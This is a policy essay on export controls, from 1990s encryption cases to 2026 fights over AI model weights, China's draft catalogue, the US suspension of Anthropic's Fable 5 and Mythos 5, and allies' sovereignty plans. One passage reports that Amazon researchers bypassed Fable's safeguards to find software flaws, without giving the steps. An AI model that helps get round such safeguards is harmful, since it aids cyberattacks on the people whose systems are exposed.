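The American government has tried before to stop the export of easily copied software. Until the end of 1996 the State Department kept strong encryption on its list of munitions, beside tanks and missiles, and exporters generally needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada, including NATO allies. American companies commonly sold foreign customers weaker versions. Web browsers for export, for example, used 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, while Americans could use 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days, using the idle time of roughly 120 computers.

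Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. The State Department let an engineer named Philip Karn export a textbook that contained encryption code but not a disk holding the same code.

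Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and then that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak.

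The government moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, but the new rules also lost in court. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled against them two to one. It objected that licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get a prompt hearing in court.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*, which people often cite as settling that code is speech, so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never decided it. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of published encryption source code without a licence, as long as the exporter notified officials, and the court sent the case back to the lower court. A judge dismissed what remained of it in 2003. The firmer precedent is *Junger v. Daley*, in which the Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the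 First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but left open whether the export rules were lawful.

The government retreated because of market and industry pressure as well as the courts. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption to customers that American firms could not supply, and the software industry had lobbied against the controls for years. In terms of the suppliers' game, outside suppliers' share of the market had become too large for American restraint to achieve much.

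### Are weights speech?

*Bernstein* and *Junger* concerned source code, which people write and read. People don't write a model's weights line by line and can't read trillions of numbers as an argument. The *Bernstein* panel expressly declined to rule on object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which weights seem to resemble more closely. But researchers publish weights so that others can study, test and modify them, much as programmers do with source code.

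Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted the program's function. Officials could likewise argue that a restriction on publishing weights is meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, whatever its developer means to express by publishing them.

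Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. The usual model is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt judicial review, and put the burden of proof on the censor. Ordinary export licensing would struggle to meet this standard because its deadlines can slip and BIS is largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act.

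These arguments are much stronger for publishing weights than for selling them. A developer that posts its weights for everyone can claim to be speaking to the public, but that claim is much weaker for a developer that sends closed weights to one company in Thailand under a commercial contract. American law could therefore let a company give a model to the whole world, including rivals, while stopping it from selling the same model to a single ally.

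### China's draft catalogue

China may soon have a standing export control on frontier model weights, though the United States has just abolished its own. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of controlled exports. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the catalogue has two parts, a list of banned exports and a much longer list of restricted ones. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the new technologies and require a licence for the other 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine.

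Of the AI items, six are bans and 17 would need licences, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The proposed bans include models trained on what Beijing classes as "core data" and certain tools for generating malicious code. For large models in general, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture and other core technology of any model that meets one of three tests:

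- training with at least 10^26 operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on a recognised ranking

ChinaTalk (2026) checked Chinese models against these tests and found that, by 20 October, none had reached 10^26 training operations. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25. Four had passed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The parameter test catches Chinese models better than the operations test because many of them save computing power by using only a fraction of their parameters for any one task. But a developer could avoid the parameter test by keeping its model just below the threshold.

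The ranking test is harder to avoid but much vaguer. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety, training efficiency and "others", and the draft does not name a ranking body. Unlike the American threshold, it moves with the frontier, so gains in efficiency will not make it obsolete.

How a company takes a restricted model abroad matters as much as the model's size:

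| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access, an app or a light version on a device | No licence |
| Installation in the Chinese developer's own data centre abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Licensing the weights to a foreign company | Licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Licence, with fast clearance promised |

The table draws on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). The commerce ministry told the South China Morning Post that open-source technology would get immediate clearance on filing, but Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the newspaper it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

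Washington and Beijing have both exempted what is already public. American rules normally require no permission to publish, while the Chinese draft may require a filing. Even if licences are granted automatically, requiring them lets officials start refusing them later. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off open models, but is not doing so now. Developers have a reason to publish their largest models before the draft rules become final.

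One duty is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters of any of the 40 technologies have had to register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. This includes transfers already under way. ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Beijing later had the deal reversed. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, a provision that may be aimed at open-weight releases.

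The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not published a final text by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, describes the final scope as undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treats the list as a proposal.

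### Chokepoints after publication

Once a developer publishes its weights, it can no longer control them. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and the Chinese government could not recall those copies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the export lawyer Joe Khawam argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. There are several possible chokepoints, and some are much stronger than others.

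Chips are the strongest point of control, but restricting them limits how much someone can use a model, not whether they can use it at all. A two-terabyte model needs at least 25 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, so four eight-chip servers can run it. Their combined TPP is 512,000, about 4 per cent of the November rule's threshold. A ministry or a criminal group could stay far below any limit, while a company with millions of users could not. Chips also limit who can train the next model. Just Security has published a similar judgement that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

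**Hosting companies** are easy to find, and most do business in the United States. Washington has discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions would also face a legal obstacle, because the main American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and defendants would surely argue that published weights qualify. These measures would mostly hurt American and allied companies and would hardly affect people who run the models on their own machines.

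Unpublished know-how can still be controlled, since open-weight developers usually keep their training code and data private. China's draft covers these, and American rules on deemed exports can cover controlled technology of the same kind. Access to hosted American models can also be controlled, because developers can close accounts they catch collecting answers for distillation. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. The article opposes a ban but calls for developers of open models to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. They would have to do this before release, while they can still change the model.

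### What a supplier can take back

A supplier can take back hosted access almost completely. It can cut off one account or one country, or shut down the whole service, and the customer then has no model to run. The customer keeps only what it has already received, including software it wrote with the model and any data it collected for distillation.

Chips stay with the buyer, but the supplier can refuse updates, repairs and newer chips, and the old ones gradually fall behind. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no kill switch. A supplier that wants more control can keep ownership of the chips and rent them out from its own data centre. That control still depends on the host government, and the Diffusion Rule required trusted operators to have procedures to prevent seizure of their chips.

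Weights are the only form of sale that a supplier cannot take back at all. A contract can forbid copying and require deletion, but the supplier cannot check that the buyer has kept no copy. The closest option to a recall is to encrypt the weights so that they run only inside approved chips, with the supplier holding the keys. That makes the sale something like hosted access on the ally's own soil, and it works only until someone breaks the hardware's protection. The copy loses value as better models appear, but a model that can already help an attacker break into a network keeps that ability.

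## What happened when the United States cut its allies off from frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, showing how quickly the government could take hosted access away from its allies. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but users abroad waited longer for Mythos, and by then the White House had begun to influence who got new American models first.

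### A restricted model and a voluntary order

Anthropic had restricted Mythos from the start. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model only to about 50 partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), Willison thought the restriction necessary because the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic also offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

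Also on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which officials would help choose.

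The order expressly did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, had secured that limit, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a licence requirement that the order had not authorised.

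### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped test Fable's safeguards. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had approved the launch, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

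Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and exempted no ally. A person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

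Officials gave several reasons. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had reported a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Amazon told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with officials on the day of the letter. Sacks wrote that the administration acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed official told Axios that the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

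In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. One unnamed source quoted in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had gained access. Anthropic, which does not allow use from within China, said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

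Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the bypass was narrow, that it had turned up only minor flaws that were already known, and that no tester had found a general way to unlock the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model impossible to misuse, and that recalling models over findings like this one would halt new releases across the industry. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

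Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could match Fable's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the test covered only what Amazon had reported, not what a more skilled attacker might have got out of Fable. Still, if a Chinese model could already do the same work, this particular bypass gave Beijing little new capability.

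### Why Anthropic could not sort users by nationality

The directive, taken literally, allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic shut them down for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

An online account usually includes an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which proves nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off Americans travelling abroad but missed a French engineer in Boston on a temporary work visa, whom the directive covered. Permanent residents were exempt, so Anthropic would also have needed to see immigration documents.

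Business customers made it even harder. One company's account may serve staff of many nationalities. Software firms also build Claude into their own products, and the users of those products never deal with Anthropic. Customers also reached the models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Even a small error rate would have caused many breaches. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people use a model, half of them foreign nationals, and that an automatic check classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It would still admit 500,000 foreign nationals and lock out 500,000 Americans. Each foreign national admitted could expose the company to penalties.

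Reddie suggested that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It meant that a rule aimed at foreigners also affected American customers. Anthropic might have found it easier to keep Mythos 5 running for its few vetted American partners, but those partners also employ foreign nationals.

### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second lets the department require a licence by letter when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used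 it to restrict people from every foreign country. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for extending the licence requirement worldwide.

Both powers also apply only to exports, and BIS's website still carried its old advice that remote use of software was not one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The essay compares this with showing a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, which is not a deemed export even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. The essay anticipates the government's reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, but argues that this is weak for the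 same reason.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested a different theory. Some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyberattack tool that the regulations cover. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute.

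On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for new controls on emerging technology, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court had little left to stop. In its November chip rule, BIS avoided the question by regulating the hardware.

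### "Trusted partners", first in Evian and then at home

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the directive. Diplomats and Lutnick discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One diplomatic source said these could be countries or companies. A list of countries would have resembled the exempt tier of the Diffusion Rule and given allied governments something to bargain for as a group. A list of companies would have let Washington approve one buyer and refuse another in the same country, as it did with chips in the UAE that July.

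The summit leaders' meeting with the AI companies produced nothing conclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but the companies and agencies on it were all American. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. This solved the sorting problem, because Anthropic now only had to check whether an organisation was on the list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

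The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public, worldwide | Small group of vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | General public, worldwide | American organisations, with talks on restoring partners abroad |

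Anthropic accepted conditions in return. Sobhan (2026) lists three from Lutnick's letter in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. He wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

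Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department had suspended the model, but according to Anthropic, testers at the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

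### Did the tool fit the purpose?

A way around a model's safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. Under the directive, Anthropic could have kept serving the American criminal while refusing a British official who wanted to repair a hospital's software. The shutdown cut off the American criminal too only because Anthropic could not carry out the rule as written.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim. She told the Financial Times that it stopped allied governments from using the models just when they were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Chatham House said that shutting out allies' AI safety institutes weakens the shared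 evidence that governments would need in a crisis, and that restricting a model around the time of its release does not slow development of the next one.

Critics also suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. The department did not restrict OpenAI's models, though they had shown comparable abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the directive. Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute.

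The best case for the directive is that officials had no other quick way to act. They believed a model on public sale could help with cyberattacks, and said its developer had refused to withdraw it. The executive order gave them no power to stop a release, but a letter under the export rules took effect at once, without public consultation. If the aim was a few weeks to strengthen government systems, a blunt temporary measure could be enough. Even the Center for American Progress, in its critical account *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

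Including allies is harder to defend. One argument for it is that a Chinese intelligence service could use an account registered in Japan or Germany, much as Chinese companies have obtained chips and computing power through friendly countries. A ban covering only hostile countries would miss that account. But a nationality rule would also miss an account the service opened through a front company in Delaware. Checking individual customers and monitoring how they use the model address both routes, and Anthropic was already keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study misuse. The emergency may have justified a short pause for everyone, but neither of the government's stated reasons shows why foreigners in particular had to lose access.

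### The White House as gatekeeper

The government had started to shape other companies' releases before it lifted the controls on Anthropic. On 25 June news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), no earlier administration request had restricted an American model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day, calling the limit a short-term step, and got approval for a broad release on 8 July. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks, who had defended the directive against Anthropic, now warned that restricting access to the best American models put Trump's AI strategy at risk.

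In mid-July, CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners for their cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but after what had happened to Anthropic, a company might reasonably have doubted that it could refuse.

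In early August, officials finalised the framework required by the executive order but did not publish it. They briefed only invited companies, according to Semafor, and others in the industry worried that firms left out would not know enough to take part. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Allies therefore could not tell whether a refusal came from a standing American policy or a one-off decision.

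Anthropic has kept later Mythos versions restricted too. It released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a small set of vetted organisations, all in the United States at launch. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

### Britain loses its early look, then regains it

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on developers to let it test models before release. It lost that access twice in September. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States.

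On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold the new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Yet OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American officials had already tested that model or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

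Reviewing a model at home before sharing it abroad is a much milder restriction than the June directive. An American agency may want to find a dangerous flaw before any foreign government, even a friendly one, learns of it. But fewer testers then see the model before the public does. The institute was among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If a domestic review takes up all the time before release, the institute cannot test a model until customers already have it.

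The British government lobbied to regain its access. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test models before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits Narayan's lobbying. Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives.

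Britain, the ally that the United States trusts with nuclear warhead designs, had lost access to unreleased software without any published rule or formal decision that it could appeal. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that when Narayan was asked how long the new arrangement would last, he said he was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

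## What do allies do when they cannot count on access?

Since June 2026, allied governments have asked Washington for guarantees, drawn up plans and held a summit, but they have committed little new money. Some companies and publicly funded projects in these countries use Chinese open-weight models, often because they are cheap.

### Germany and the European Union

On 2 November the German government presented a plan to make the country a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030. It contains 18 measures, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026). The government aims to quadruple AI data-centre capacity from its 2025 level and, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, to help create at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030. Officials also want to keep access to the leading foreign models. Two weeks earlier, two German ministries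 had signed a letter of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for industry, according to taz's *Wo Deutschland mit KI punkten könnte*.

The clearest funding behind the laboratory target is a €125 million contest that SPRIND, a federal innovation agency, launched before the June cutoff. According to Calea Europeană's *Germania lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro*, up to ten teams can get €3 million each, then up to six can get €8 million, and then up to three can get €15.5 million. A team funded at every stage would receive at most €26.5 million over two years. The contest's coordinator called the money only a first step and hoped it would attract billions from private investors.

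EU leaders held their first summit devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. They did not plan to take decisions there, according to Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), which drew on reports by Le Monde and Reuters. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that Europe needed at least €500 billion for "tech sovereignty", which covers chips and computing power as well as models. Most of that money is not yet secured, and she promised a financing proposal by the end of the month. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027.

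Europe already runs 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). The Commission plans seven much larger "gigafactories" and hopes to raise about €30 billion for them from public and private sources. Arab48 reports that a dispute among member states over the EU's 2028–2034 budget is delaying them.

Even if the whole €30 billion arrives, it will buy relatively little computing capacity. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced $500 billion for their Stargate data centres, later planned at about ten gigawatts, or roughly $50 billion a gigawatt. At that price the seven gigafactories would have perhaps 0.7 gigawatts in total, less than the first stage of the Abu Dhabi cluster that American companies are helping to build.

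### Canada, Japan and Australia

Canada's main AI company, Cohere, struck a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026. Fortune (2026) presented it as part of an effort by "middle powers", meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China, to find a place in the industry. By October, Canada and the EU were preparing a broader partnership, partly to strengthen their bargaining position, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), from the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank.

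Japan was already funding its own models before the cutoff, but some of them are built on Chinese ones. In March, Rakuten launched the partly government-funded Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model. People then found from its configuration files that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A second state-funded Japanese model, from the company Abeja, uses Alibaba's Qwen, as does Singapore's Sea-Lion.

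Australia appears mainly in other people's proposals. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, suggests it as a host for data centres and a likely member of an allied AI project. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Britain chose to lobby Washington to restore its access to unreleased models, and succeeded.

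### Moving to Chinese models

The German search engine Ecosia stopped using models from France's Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer. Ecosia's chief executive said that switching to Chinese models had halved costs and improved overall performance. Mistral now offers GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu on European hardware, according to taz's *Die gefährliche Abhängigkeit von den USA*, an opinion piece by a machine-learning researcher at the University of Tübingen.

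The best figures on public projects come from the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It covers 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of these projects are language models, and the developers of 40 have disclosed how they built them. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and four did both. So 23 of the 40, or 58 per cent, rely at least partly on somebody else's weights. The index covers both friendly and unfriendly countries, and these totals do not separate Chinese weights from American or French ones.

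### Build a frontier model

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argues that Europe must train its own frontier models because it cannot assume it will always have access to the best foreign ones. CursDeGuvernare reports that he called it a "total trap" to concentrate on industrial applications and leave the underlying models to the United States and China. Mensch would gain from such a policy. Leicht, long sceptical of the idea, came close to the same view in June. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written days after the cutoff, argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and Washington stays unpredictable, a country needs its own frontier model at almost any price.

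In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht later put the price at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. OpenAI and its partners announced the same sum for Stargate, also over four years. The EU, Canada and Australia together produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year would be about half of one per cent of their output. To fund this alone, Germany would have to spend about 2.5 per cent of its output, more than it spent on defence in 2024.

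Computing power is the harder constraint. The Tübingen researcher estimates that the world's AI data centres could run 42 million "virtual workers" at about one kilowatt each. That is 35 million workers, or 35 gigawatts, in the United States, 5 million in China and 2 million in Europe. If all of Europe quadrupled its capacity, as Germany has promised to do, it would have 8 gigawatts in 2030, less than a quarter of what the United States has now. China has more than twice Europe's present capacity but still trails the American laboratories.

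At Stargate's prices, $500 billion would add about ten gigawatts of data center capacity, if the coalition spent nothing on staff or electricity. That might be enough for one serious competitor. But the chips would still be American, so Washington could restrict new purchases. It could not switch off the chips already running in France.

Leicht expects the United States to resist by offering individual members data-centre investment or exemptions from export controls if they leave. The proposed remedy is for members to commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance. Money would not guarantee success. Leicht points out that Meta's frontier laboratory is struggling and that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic.

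Some researchers think the race to build the largest language models is a mistake. Björn Ommer, who heads a computer-vision group at the University of Munich, told journalists that chasing them would not produce sovereignty. He would rather see Germany lead in physical and industrial AI, where it would face less competition. Mensch objects that whoever controls the model would still control the factory that runs on it. Mistral also sells to manufacturers, including Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

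### Trade something the supplier needs

In his essay *Alliance Engine*, Leicht proposes a bargain in which American laboratories would supply the models and Europe would supply factories, industrial data and engineering expertise. American companies would also get sites and electricity for data centres that they have trouble building at home. European governments would encourage and subsidise joint ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. Each side would then need the other too much to break the deal.

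The economist Cristina Caffarra has criticized the idea of "middle power leverage" twice. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) focuses on who captures the value once a factory depends on an outside model. *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) adds that the larger share goes to whoever can more easily walk away, and that contracts rarely hold as circumstances change. As a precedent, Caffarra cites the app stores and search engines on which European firms built businesses, expecting fair terms that they did not get.

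An example shows where the two differ. Suppose a factory and a laboratory together create a value of 100, and each receives what it could earn elsewhere plus half of what is left.

| | Factory could earn elsewhere | Laboratory could earn elsewhere | Factory's share | Laboratory's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before integration** | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| **Factory can no longer switch** | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
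| **Neither can leave** | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Caffarra expects the middle row. The factory has rebuilt its processes around one model, while the laboratory can sell to thousands of other customers. Leicht is betting on something like the bottom row. That is plausible only if governments bargain together, because losing one factory would matter little to a laboratory.

The compute figures support Caffarra on sites and power. If American companies doubled Europe's two gigawatts, they would add only about 6 per cent to what the United States already has at home. They also hold about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, against 15 per cent for European providers, according to Alemanno in *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*. Europe has more leverage through ASML, whose machines chipmakers cannot replace.

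A deal with a laboratory would not have protected Europe's access in June either, because the American government, not Anthropic, ended the service. Any useful guarantee must therefore come from that government. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that allies pool their bargaining assets and negotiate for access as a bloc before anyone spends $500 billion. Even if the talks failed, the allies would have formed the alliance they would need to build a joint model.

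### Rely on open weights

Using published weights is by far the cheapest option. Four servers can hold a two-terabyte model, although a national service would need many more, and Ecosia's experience suggests that running costs can also fall. The Tübingen researcher compares Chinese open models to imported solar panels, which keep working if the exporter stops selling. American subscriptions are more like oil and gas, since the supplier can cut them off.

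But AI models go out of date faster than solar panels. The best Chinese models are already about three to nine months behind the leading models, so if Beijing ended open releases, a company that kept its last downloaded model would be 15 to 21 months behind a year later, unless it trained the model further. Open-weight licences generally permit that, but Europe is short of the computing power it requires.

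Beijing may well restrict future releases. In July Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as severe as a ban on publication. After the ministry proposed export controls in October, CNAS (2026) saw in them a possible shift away from China's long embrace of open weights, in a commentary titled *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

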